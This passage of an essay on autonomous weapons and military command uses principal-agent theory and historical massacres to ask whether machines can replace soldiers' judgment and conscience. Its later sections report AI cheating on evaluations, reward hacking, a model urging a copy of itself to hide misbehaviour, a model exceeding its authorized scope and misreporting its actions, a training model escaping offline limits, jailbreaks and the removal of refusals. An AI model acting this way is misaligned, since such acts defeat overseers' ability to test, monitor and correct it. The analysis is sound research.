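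War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes three small games which suggest that the scenario strongly affects whether AI models escalate. Two nuclear states, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. When the models set their own aims, they found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third game, Red had the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed. Each version was run only a few times, and the setup differed from Payne's in more than one way, so the cause remains uncertain.

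If the result holds up, it is directly relevant to judgment. A general who tells her staff to settle a border dispute on favorable terms expects them to know, without being told, that they should avoid a nuclear war. A model that lets the stated objective override every unstated limit has missed the purpose of the order. But a human team given the same instruction might also have escalated, and these games had no human team for comparison.

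Planning also requires more ordinary skills, such as calculating, reasoning about geography and remembering material over long periods. Military Strategy Magazine reports that the US Army War College, in experiments with staff officers, found language models unreliable at all three. These weaknesses seem easier to fix than a misread purpose, since software can supply a calculator and a map. Newer models may already do better.

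### The open sea and the person who watches it

Defenders of autonomous weapons have a reply that does not depend on any of these scores. Will Thibeau's essay on weapons control statuses, which The Blaze reprinted as *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, treats a lack of contextual judgment as a problem only where targets are hard to tell apart. Ramos concedes much of this and thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over the open ocean and in structured airspace. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly concludes that the faults of unreliable weapons in general limit where and how armies may use them but do not support a blanket verdict.

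This is true of a weapon that hunts large warships in an empty sea, because it will rarely meet a case its rules don't fit. But militaries are extending AI beyond such places. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the most urgent problem is the use of modern machine learning in a wider range of settings than older, more bounded systems, rather than autonomy itself.

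Even a bounded setting can change, as the Taiwan Strait would if refugee boats set out. A human gunner on weapons free who sees a deck crowded with families will hold his fire, although nobody has told him that civilians are now at sea. If a machine that recognizes only hulls replaces him, someone else must watch for such changes, which the gunner did without being assigned to.

A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. This approach suits the open sea, where the important decision is whether a stretch of water is suitable for the weapon at all, but someone has to keep making that decision after activation.

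The person keeping watch also needs time to do it. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article on Ukraine, describes human safeguards that exist only in name once there are too many targets and the fighting is too fast for operators to keep up. One Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. An army under such pressure wants autonomous weapons because it is short of people, so it will have few to spare for watching an apparently empty sea.

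Commanders could make the machines' permission to fire depend on someone keeping watch. Suppose they surround the hunting area with a belt of sea 30 kilometers wide and allow for boats that travel at up to 15 kilometers an hour. A boat needs two hours to cross the belt, so if a search finds both the belt and the hunting area empty, no refugees can reach the hunting area for two hours. The permission could expire after two hours unless someone searched again and renewed it. If the watcher fell asleep or the link failed, the machines would stop firing when the permission ran out.

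A ferry doing 60 kilometers an hour would cross the same belt in 30 minutes, so the guarantee holds only for the boats the planners considered. It would not help if the enemy began carrying prisoners on its warships, because the sea would look the same. An enemy could also disable the weapons within two hours by jamming the link, and commanders want autonomous weapons largely so that they can keep fighting through jamming. A longer permission would let them do so, but nobody would be checking whether the sea was still empty.

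## Conscience and the refusal of unlawful orders

A soldier uses judgment to carry out an order's purpose, but his conscience may lead him to refuse an order because its purpose is criminal. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that armies depend on such refusals, and that a machine would carry out a criminal order as readily as a lawful one. If they are right, premise 4 of the delegation argument is false, because command depends partly on conscience, which machines lack.

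People use "refusal" for three different things:

- Legal duty: a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one so plainly criminal that he cannot plead obedience afterwards.
- Mercy: a soldier may spare an enemy whom the law of war allows him to kill.
- Mass refusal: so many soldiers decline to act against the population that a ruler cannot use the army to stay in power.

A machine might match soldiers in one of these and not in the others.

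### The killings at Kafr Qasim

Israel went to war with Egypt on October 29, 1956, and expected Jordan to join in. Kafr Qasim, an Arab village of just under 2,000 people, lay close to the Jordanian border. Its people were Israeli citizens under military government, with a curfew from ten every night. At about one in the afternoon on the 29th, when many villagers were away at work, the brigade commander, Colonel Issachar Shadmi, decided to move the start of the curfew to five. The village headman heard of the change at half past four and asked what would happen to the roughly 400 people still out.

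Shadmi gave the order to Major Shmuel Malinki, who commanded a battalion of border police. Malinki testified that he asked what to do about people who came home without knowing of the new curfew, and that Shadmi answered with an Arabic phrase for the dead, "God have mercy on him". Shadmi denied it. Malinki told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after five and to make no arrests. Between five and half past six, a platoon under Lieutenant Gavriel Dahan shot villagers as they came home. It killed 19 men, six women and 23 children aged eight to 17, which makes 48 people. (Some counts add an unborn child.)

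Other officers had the same order and did not carry it out. The prosecutor told the court that two other squads under Malinki had not acted on it, according to JTA's *Israel Policemen Charged with Disobeying Orders in Killing of 47 Arabs*. The Conversation's *Remembering the Palestinians murdered at Kafr Qasim six decades ago* says two of three units did not carry it out, and +972 Magazine's *‘Bad apple’ narrative still rotten 57 years after Kafr Qasim Massacre* says seven of eight officers did not. These sources count different things, but each describes only one unit that obeyed. Not all of the others refused openly, and one company commander left the decision to his platoon leaders.

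If eight autonomous guns had been set to follow that order, and each had met as many people as Dahan's platoon did, they would have killed 384 people in total. But a gun that could not fire on unarmed people would have killed nobody, even in Kafr Qasim, where human conscience did not prevent the killings.

According to Akevot, an Israeli research institute that publishes records of the case, an army inquiry reached no firm conclusion about what Shadmi had said, and a government commission believed him without giving its reasons. *Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), a history of the trial, dismisses his later claim that he had ordered courteous treatment of law-abiding Arabs. This dispute is a point in favor of machines with fixed settings. An officer can hint at murder to soldiers, but somebody would have had to enter "anyone outdoors after 17:00" into an automated gun, and investigators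 could have found the entry.

### The black flag test

The trial took about 100 sessions. According to Akevot, the military court convicted eight of the eleven defendants in October 1958 and sentenced them to between seven and 17 years in prison. All eight were free by November 1959. Another court acquitted Shadmi of the killings and gave him a token fine for changing the curfew without authority.

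Judge Benjamin Halevy ruled that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order, and may not disobey merely because they suspect that an order is illegal. But they must refuse one whose illegality flies over it "like a black flag". He said such illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided the eye is not blind and the heart not corrupt. The test suits a policeman at a roadside with no lawyer to ask, and under it his revulsion counts as evidence that an order is illegal.

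The prosecutor cited the officers who held their fire to show that Dahan and his men knew the order was illegal, and the court used their example to reject Dahan's claim that he had no choice. Halevy convicted the eight men because they were responsible for their decision to obey, but he treated their limited role as a reason not to impose life sentences. He said that none of them had initiated the order and that all had acted "as instruments in transmitting and implementing it", according to Time's *Israel Day of Atonement*.

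Outside the clearest cases, people disagree about whether an order is manifestly unlawful. The Los Angeles Times' *4 Israel Soldiers Convicted of Brutality in Arab's Death* reports that in 1989 an Israeli military judge called an order to beat stone throwers "manifestly illegal", although soldiers had obeyed it and gone further. Just Security reports that a former legal adviser to Israel's security service argued that the order for a May 2023 airstrike had been manifestly unlawful because commanders knew that about ten innocent civilians would die. He contrasted it with earlier strikes, after which commanders had denied knowing that civilians would die. An engineer who wanted to program the test would have to settle such disputes beforehand.

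### How rarely people refuse

Conscience may restrain soldiers less often than the Kafr Qasim case suggests. In *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning (1992) studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. On July 13, 1942, its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had orders to kill the Jews of Józefów in Poland, except for men fit for forced labor. Trapp, in tears, offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen men, roughly one in forty, stepped forward. The battalion killed about 1,500 people that day, and although more men dropped out once the shooting began, Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of those assigned to shoot carried on.

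The men at Józefów were offered the chance to step out, so those who shot could not say they had been forced. That makes Józefów stronger evidence than most cases of obedience. It also shows that a refusal may save nobody, because the men who dropped out spared only themselves and others did the shooting. In the villages near Kafr Qasim, an officer who refused kept a whole unit from firing. Conscience therefore protects people best when the person who refuses can stop the operation, and few people in an army are in that position.

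Even so, the revulsion of the men who kept shooting changed how the killing was organized. After Józefów, the battalion's superiors gave much of the direct killing to auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war, and used the policemen more to round people up and load them onto trains. Browning attributes this partly to the strain on the men. So even where human reluctance didn't prevent murder, it created a problem the organizers had to work around, which they would not have had with machines.

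Renic and Schwarz argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous weapons are more likely to speed up cold, methodical killing than to prevent it. They accept the point made by defenders of these weapons that machines don't rape, panic or take revenge, but reply that many of the worst killings were of this methodical kind. Their cases include colonial campaigns, Nazi Germany and the American war in Vietnam, where the "body count" became the measure of success and gave units a reason to classify the dead as enemies. They stress that they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide.

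Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who described three ways people lose their inhibitions against violence. Authorization lets them feel that someone else has already made the moral decision. Routine breaks killing into small technical tasks, so they have no occasion to ask whether to do it. Dehumanization removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz argue that an autonomous weapon strengthens all three, since operators defer to a calculation they can't follow, have seconds to react, and see people as data that match a pattern.

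One of the men convicted over Kafr Qasim later said that they had acted automatically and didn't think, which fits this account well. But the historical cases are awkward for the conclusion, because in each one the killers were people, and the system silenced their consciences without any autonomous weapon. Renic and Schwarz answer that human-run systems constantly fall short of moral standards, whereas the machine lacks "the very capacity" to meet them. That difference matters only to the extent that people use the capacity, as a minority did at Józefów.

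### The argument from the freedom not to shoot

Two Israeli law professors object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never break the law. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, grant for the sake of argument that machines will follow the rules as well as soldiers or better. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The law of war permits soldiers to kill lawful targets but never obliges them to.
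2. A human soldier can therefore decline to shoot, whether from pity, on principle or on a whim.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such choice. Once someone has deployed it, it attacks whatever its instructions cover.
4. It is part of human dignity that people can shape what happens to them and others, and that nobody's fate is sealed in advance.
5. So autonomous weapons take something of moral value away from both the attacker and the target, however lawfully they kill.

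Shany and Shereshevsky's main illustration is George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". The philosopher Michael Walzer collected several such stories, and Shany and Shereshevsky think they show that soldiers can step outside the role the war gives them. They also argue that machines attacking every lawful target all the time would turn a legal permission to attack into something close to total war.

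To illustrate the argument, suppose that soldiers could lawfully kill 1,000 enemies but spare 50, and that they also unlawfully kill 20 civilians. Machines in their place would kill all 1,000 enemies but only five civilians. The machines would commit a quarter as many unlawful killings but kill 1,005 people in total, compared with the soldiers' 970. A commander may answer that the 50 spared enemies will later shoot at his troops. Nobody knows how often soldiers show mercy. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed that at most a quarter of riflemen in the Second World War fired their weapons, but historians have found no records to support his figure, and fear could explain it as well as mercy could.

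Premise 1 is right about the law of war, but a soldier is also bound by the law of his own army, which can order him to fire on a lawful target and punish him if he refuses. Orwell was free not to fire because nobody had ordered him to. Much of the freedom not to attack belongs to commanders, who would keep it when they used machines.

This also weakens premise 3. A commander can tell a machine to attack tanks and leave infantry alone, or set it to weapons hold, so it need not use all the force the law allows. But he cannot arrange for it to spare someone at the last minute, as a soldier might spare a man with his trousers down. That is a real loss at rifle range, but a much smaller one for artillery, whose crews rarely see the people they kill.

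The premise about dignity is the most problematic, because Shany and Shereshevsky require so little to satisfy it. They conclude that their objection mostly does not apply to software that recommends targets for people to approve, because the person keeps a formal power to refuse, even if he nearly always defers to the software, and the target therefore keeps some hope. But an officer who approves a target every minute or two, without seeing anyone, is unlikely to notice the trousers. It is hard to see why his approval should preserve the dignity of the people on the list if a commander's choice of time, place and target does not.

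Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the objection could be outweighed if machines greatly reduced suffering. They also concede that engineers might build machines that sometimes hold back when the law would let them fire, which would weaken the argument from the law's structure. They are less sure that such machines would answer the argument from dignity, since the mercy would also be programmed. They see few signs that any state plans to build them.

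### Refusal by design

Other lawyers have proposed machines that would refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, call for "robot rules of engagement" on disobedience. Their proposal concerns future robots with far more capable AI than today's weapons have. After receiving an order, such a robot would keep verifying the target and reassessing proportionality. It would also look for signs that the human was acting from revenge or self-preservation. If it found them, it would reject the order even if the order complied with the law of war. A separate component would make each of these determinations.

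The standard for refusing orders varies by country. By one account, an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while German practice also requires an order to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. An allied force would therefore have to decide which country's standard its robots should follow.

Grimal and Pollard compare robot refusal to the device that stops an aircraft from stalling by overriding the pilot. They acknowledge in a note that a malfunctioning device of this kind led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max. The two crashes that prompted the grounding killed 346 people, as pilots struggled against a system that was correcting for an error they hadn't made. A weapon that wrongly refuses to fire could likewise leave a platoon undefended.

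O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a broader proposal about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. They want designers to make these agents refuse to break a core set of laws even when their principals tell them to. The alternative, they warn, is "AI henchmen", loyal to their users and indifferent to the law. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments. Their proposal would place legal duties on the agents without making them legal persons. This conflicts with the view that a weapon can never be an addressee of the law, though a state could get much the same result by placing the duty on whoever builds or deploys the agent.

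In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution setting out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models. The company reasons that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The other proposals mainly concern unlawful orders, but this one is meant to preserve the possibility of mass refusal even when an order is legal.

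A rule against firing on civilians might not stop a robot in a case like Kafr Qasim, because a commander who wanted the killing could describe the villagers as infiltrators. Dahan's men could see women and children in front of them, and one survivor recalled that the passengers on his truck offered their identity cards. A robot would need to give more weight to what it observed than to what its commander had told it. In 2025, attackers persuaded an AI model that a real intrusion was a defensive exercise because the model gave more weight to their description than to what it observed.

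Experiments with language models give some idea of how reliable designed refusal is. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people instructed either a human or a machine to report die rolls, with more money for higher numbers. Language models were far more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat outright. Explicit prohibitions that named the task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. People also asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a vague goal, such as maximizing profit, instead of spelling out the lie. This resembles Malinki's account of Shadmi's answer, and it undercuts the advantage of fixed settings, because a commander whose machine understands hints does not have to state an unlawful order.

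In *AgentHarm* (2025), Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues gave AI agents 110 openly malicious tasks, including fraud and harassment. Leading models carried out many of them without a jailbreak, and simple, standard jailbreak prompts made refusals even rarer. Neither experiment involved military orders, and newer models have since replaced those tested. A closer test would give a model pairs of orders that differ in one fact, such as whether the people on the road are armed, and count both the criminal orders it obeys and the lawful ones it rejects.

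### Who sets the rule, and who can remove it

How often a refusal program blocks lawful orders matters because nearly all orders are lawful. If ten out of 100,000 orders were manifestly unlawful, and the program blocked nine of those ten and wrongly blocked 1 percent of the rest, it would block about 1,000 lawful orders, or about 110 for every unlawful order it blocked. Officers would soon have good reason to ask for an override, and would ask for one. That override would then also be available when someone gave an unlawful order.

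Someone also has to write the rule for which orders a machine refuses. If a manufacturer writes it, a private company gains a veto over a government's orders, which is roughly what the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic in February 2026. If the army writes it, the institution that gives the orders decides which ones its machines will refuse. A legislature could set the rule by statute, but soldiers and contractors would still control the software, and they may find it easy to remove refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that they could switch off most refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models by erasing one pattern in each model's internal activity, with little effect on its other abilities. Anthropic states in its constitution that the document covers its general-access models and that some specialized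 models do not fully fit it.

A conscience differs from a refusal rule mainly because the people giving orders did not supply it and cannot remove it. The officers who held their fire near Kafr Qasim applied standards that Shadmi and Malinki had not given them and could not take away. A machine that rejects Malinki's order because of a rule is obeying an earlier order from somebody else. This would make no difference to the villagers, provided the rule worked and was still in place that afternoon. Anthropic hopes for something closer to conscience, since it wants Claude to care about the reasons behind a refusal. But it also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct or retrain it, so even a sincere willingness to refuse would last only as long as the people in charge of training left it alone.

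Whether a machine's rule against obeying unlawful orders can stop a ruler from turning his forces on the population depends almost entirely on who can remove the rule. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A single refusal is seldom enough, however. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army into Beijing in May 1989, his superiors replaced him and sent the army anyway, though they still had to find another general and soldiers who were willing to go.

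With armed machines, a ruler needs fewer people who are willing to carry out unlawful orders. If only 5 percent of an army of 20,000 would fire on a crowd, the ruler has 1,000 willing soldiers, far too few if it takes 10,000 to hold the capital. If armed robots could hold it with 200 operators, he would have five times as many people as he needed. Missiles that seek out warships don't pose this danger because they cannot control a street. For ground robots and small armed drones, a legislature could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the machine refusing orders. It could require several people from separate institutions to authorize each deployment at home, so that the ruler would need their cooperation as well.

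## Principal-agent theory and the reasons subordinates comply

Few orders are criminal, so commanders usually worry less about refusal than about whether subordinates will carry out lawful orders as intended. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who often has different information or aims. Principal-agent theory helps test premise 4 of the delegation argument because it tries to explain why orders and supervision work on people.

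### Hidden information, hidden action and incomplete contracts

Even before the principal delegates anything, the agent usually knows more about himself than the principal does, which economists call hidden information. The law professor Kolt (2025), whose *Governing AI Agents* applies the theory to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks, notes that a job candidate knows more about her own weaknesses than the employer does. Similarly, a platoon leader choosing a gunner for a night checkpoint can read a soldier's record, but the soldier knows better than the leader does whether he panics in the dark.

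Once the gunner is at his post, the difficulty is hidden action. In the morning, the platoon leader learns that no car bomb got through, but cannot tell from this whether the gunner watched the road all night or slept on a night when no bomber came.

In theory, a contract could align the two men by setting a reward or penalty for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why real contracts fall short. People can't foresee everything, and drafting terms for what they do foresee takes time and money. Courts also can't verify some of the facts that the terms would depend on. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop.

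Economists suggest that a principal can sometimes solve the incentive problem by selling the project to the agent, who then keeps whatever it earns and so has every reason to do it well. Governments once did something similar with privateers, who could keep the enemy merchant ships they captured. But a platoon guarding a road produces nothing it could keep, because the benefit goes to the town and the army. Commanders therefore need to watch soldiers and punish them, or find soldiers who share their goals.

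### Feaver's theory of military obedience

The political scientist Peter Feaver applied this theory to armed forces in *Armed Servants* (2003). In his account, the principals are a country's civilian leaders and the agent is its military. The military "works" when it does what the civilians want and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences instead. By this definition, even a general who energetically expands a war that the president told him to limit is shirking.

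In Feaver's theory, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarizes it, civilians decide how intrusively to monitor the military, and are likely to monitor less intrusively when monitoring costs more. The military decides whether to obey by considering how far its preferences differ from its instructions and how likely civilians are to catch and punish disobedience. In this account, obedience is never automatic, even in a professional army.

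Feaver was arguing against Samuel Huntington, whose classic theory held that civilians control officers best by making them professionals and leaving them to run their own affairs. Feaver found that, by many of Huntington's own indicators, American civilians did not do this during the Cold War. His theory also offers an explanation for the friction of the 1990s. Monitoring had become easier, the military expected less punishment, and its preferences had moved away from the civilians'. Under those conditions, the theory predicts both intrusive monitoring and shirking. *Agency Theory*, an article introducing Feaver's book, also describes Michael Desch's rival theory that civilian control is weakest when the outside threat is lowest. Both theories fit the 1990s, so evidence from that decade can't show which is right.

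Detection doesn't always lead to punishment. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two generals they consider clearly insubordinate. Douglas MacArthur defied President Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell undermined President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Both presidents knew what their generals were doing, but only Truman dismissed his general.

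### When it pays to comply

The simplest version of the theory needs only three quantities. An agent gains *b* by deviating from instructions, the principal detects the deviation with probability *q*, and the agent then suffers a penalty *F*. The agent complies if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain:

*q* × *F* ≥ *b*

Suppose a gunner would gain 10 units of utility by sleeping at his post and lose 50 if punished for it.

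| Situation | *b* | *q* | *F* | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sergeant walks the line | 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | He stays awake |
| The sergeant is elsewhere | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | He sleeps |
| The sergeant is elsewhere, but the penalty is double | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | He stays awake, but only just |
| The sergeant is elsewhere, but the gunner is rested | 4 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | He stays awake |

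The condition assumes that the principal punishes everything he detects. If he punished only half of it, the expected penalty in the first row would fall to 7.5 and the gunner would sleep in that case too.

Soldiers also comply for reasons that don't depend on anyone catching them. Major Trapp had let the policemen at Józefów step out, so fear of official punishment can't explain why most of them kept shooting. Some may have feared the contempt of their comrades, a penalty no superior needs to impose. Guilt is another, and it applies even when nobody is watching, because a man knows what he has done. If *G* is the gunner's penalty from guilt, he complies when *qF* + *G* ≥ *b*. With the sergeant elsewhere and *G* at 6, the total is 11, and he stays awake. *Principled Agents* (2017) similarly extends Feaver's theory by adding the culture of each military service as a reason for compliance.

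### What the three quantities mean for a machine

A penalty deters only an agent that has something to lose. Kolt quotes two legal scholars who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", which need not include money or freedom. Engineers could design machines to value such things, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent that valued its own funds would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. An army that designed a weapon to avoid being scrapped would likewise give it a new motive to disobey.

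An autonomous gun has no motive to sleep on duty or loot, and defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly count that as an advantage. But Kolt observes that AI agents often cause harm through incompetence, whereas human agents often cause it through disloyalty. A court-martial would not make a gun any better at recognizing an ambulance.

But *b* remains even when the agent has no motives. For a machine trained to maximize a score, *b* is the extra score it gets by departing from what people wanted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for scoring points. The designers had assumed that more points meant better racing, but the system learned to circle a few targets that gave points and never finished the race.

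The condition *qF* ≥ *b* does apply during this kind of training, in which software tries many actions and adjusts the system toward those that score higher. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra points and graders deduct 50 whenever they notice it. If they notice it 30 percent of the time, the shortcut loses 5 points on average, and training weakens it. If they notice it only 10 percent of the time, it gains 5 points, and training strengthens it. Careless graders have the same effect on the machine as an absent sergeant has on the gunner. But the sergeant can come back, whereas a commander who receives the finished machine can't correct its behavior by threatening it.

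In the field, detection still helps, but only because someone can then stop, repair or withdraw the machine. Control therefore depends on choosing the right system, specifying its task and limits well, monitoring it, and being able to stop it in time. An incident at OpenAI shows how long the delay between detecting a problem and stopping the system can be. On September 20, 2026, a model in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In that time, the gun would have met about 30 more cars at a checkpoint where one arrived every five minutes.

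Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's decision carried out. A supervisor who has a stop button but only a blurred picture and nine seconds to act has formal authority but little real authority. Kolt notes that switching off an AI agent may do too much harm when a lot depends on it, and a platoon under attack depends heavily on its gun.

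Some machines will also delegate to others, as when one drone assigns targets to the rest of a swarm. The common law of agency, the Anglo-American law on people who act for others, normally lets an agent appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an unforeseen emergency when the agent and principal can't communicate. Kolt thinks lawmakers could adapt this rule to AI agents. But in a war with constant jamming, drones would be out of contact so often that the emergency exception could apply most of the time.

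### Gaps that people fill and machines may not

People can work with incomplete contracts because they share unwritten rules. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention it.

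She does so because the contract has implied terms. If she broke the vase, the owner might charge her for it or fire her, other employers might hear about it, and she would probably feel ashamed. Both know this when they agree to the job, so he can hire her without listing everything breakable. The captain at the mined bridge likewise relied on implied terms to protect a family camped at the ford.

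Giving the robot a rule about vases, or a general rule against disturbing its surroundings, would not be enough either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody may care about the vase, unless the patients consider it sacred. They conclude that a machine needs to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation and count that condemnation against an action.

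Machines have come much closer to the first of these abilities since 2018. A current language model can explain why a mover should walk around a vase, or why troops should not clear a campsite by firing at it. The second ability is harder to establish because, as with a backbrief, a correct description doesn't prove that the system will act on it. War also makes prediction harder, since soldiers may have to destroy a bridge that they had to protect the day before.

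Giving the explicit task a stronger reward can make matters worse. Economists have shown that when an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong reward for that one draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Weapons designers face an acute form of this problem because they can easily count destroyed tanks but not the civilians who would have died if a machine had been less careful. Judging American units by body count in Vietnam had a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may sometimes need to weaken or omit the reward for the measurable task.

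### Recent tests of two OpenAI models

In two tests from 2026, general-purpose AI models departed from what people wanted without any of a soldier's motives. The models write software and operate computers, and neither is a weapon.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR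 scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest is roughly level with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of it. An army choosing between systems would face a new form of the hidden-information problem, because the results of its tests of what a system can do would depend on whether the system cheated.

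People also cheat on tests. In 2014, the US Air Force found that dozens of nuclear missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in sharing answers to proficiency exams. But their motive was easy to understand, because perfect scores helped their careers, and the Air Force could change what the scores counted for. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might prevent some of the cheating.

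In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In some internal tests, the model had gone beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and had not accurately disclosed its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorization.

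The model had also improved by becoming less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The new model shirked less than its predecessor in the everyday sense but more in Feaver's sense. Armies face a similar trade-off with lieutenants, whom they want to be both persistent and obedient, and they manage it partly by promoting people whose judgment they have come to know.

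These results have little bearing on the tank-hunting drone, which only matches images and has no plan that could lead it outside its task. They are much more relevant to the robots that engineers might give the goal of getting as many trucks as possible across a river. Such robots would need the persistence that OpenAI was trying to improve, and could have the same trouble respecting limits. OpenAI's decision also shows that selection can work. The company found the fault before release and held the model back. A government could do the same with a weapon that failed its review, if it could delay deployment.

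### What testing and logging can establish

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply, with good reason, that an army can examine a machine far more thoroughly than a soldier. Unlike with a recruit, testers can put the same gun through the same situation 10,000 times, or change one detail and run it again. They can also copy a version that behaves well and restore it if an update goes wrong. Kolt adds that developers know a system's technical design and training data, and can have it record its activities automatically. A log from the checkpoint would show where the car was and when the gun fired, while a frightened gunner might misremember both. For many practical purposes, this would largely solve the problem of hidden action.

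It would not fully solve the problem of hidden information, because a capable system may behave differently when it is under test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the faults were so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It gave the company credit for not training the model against its written reasoning, which might have taught it to hide its intentions. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

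METR would therefore worry more if a future model seemed much better behaved. Suppose a model breaks its limits in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and monitors catch 90 of those cases. After retraining, they catch only nine. If they still catch 90 percent of violations, the true number has fallen to ten and the retraining has worked. But if the model has learned to avoid detection and monitors now catch only 10 percent, the true number is 90, barely lower than before. METR says that telling these cases apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release. An army that buys its software from a contractor would have to write that access into the contract.

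Logs record what a machine did, but researchers are still working out how to tell what information an AI system has and whether it reports that information accurately. A drone that explodes on its target may destroy part of its log. AI agents can also produce logs much faster than people can check them. Kolt considers it promising but risky to use other AI systems as monitors, since they could fail in the same ways as the systems they monitor.

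Armies could test the gun with unannounced inspections, as they have long done with sentries. On ordinary nights, officers could send remotely driven cars toward it at random times, mixed in with real traffic and indistinguishable from it, so the gun could not behave differently during inspections. Fifty cars a month would provide 600 observations a year on the actual road and in its actual weather. That is too few to detect an error that occurs once in several thousand cars, and the tests would cover only the kinds of driver that inspectors chose to imitate.

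## Military discipline and punishment

An officer who finds a sentry asleep during an unannounced inspection can have him court-martialed. If an autonomous gun fails the same inspection, the officer can withdraw it or send it for repair, but he cannot punish it. Critics think this difference matters because fear of punishment may be part of what makes it safe to leave a soldier alone with a loaded weapon. If so, premise 4 of the delegation argument is false.

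### What military law adds to civilian law

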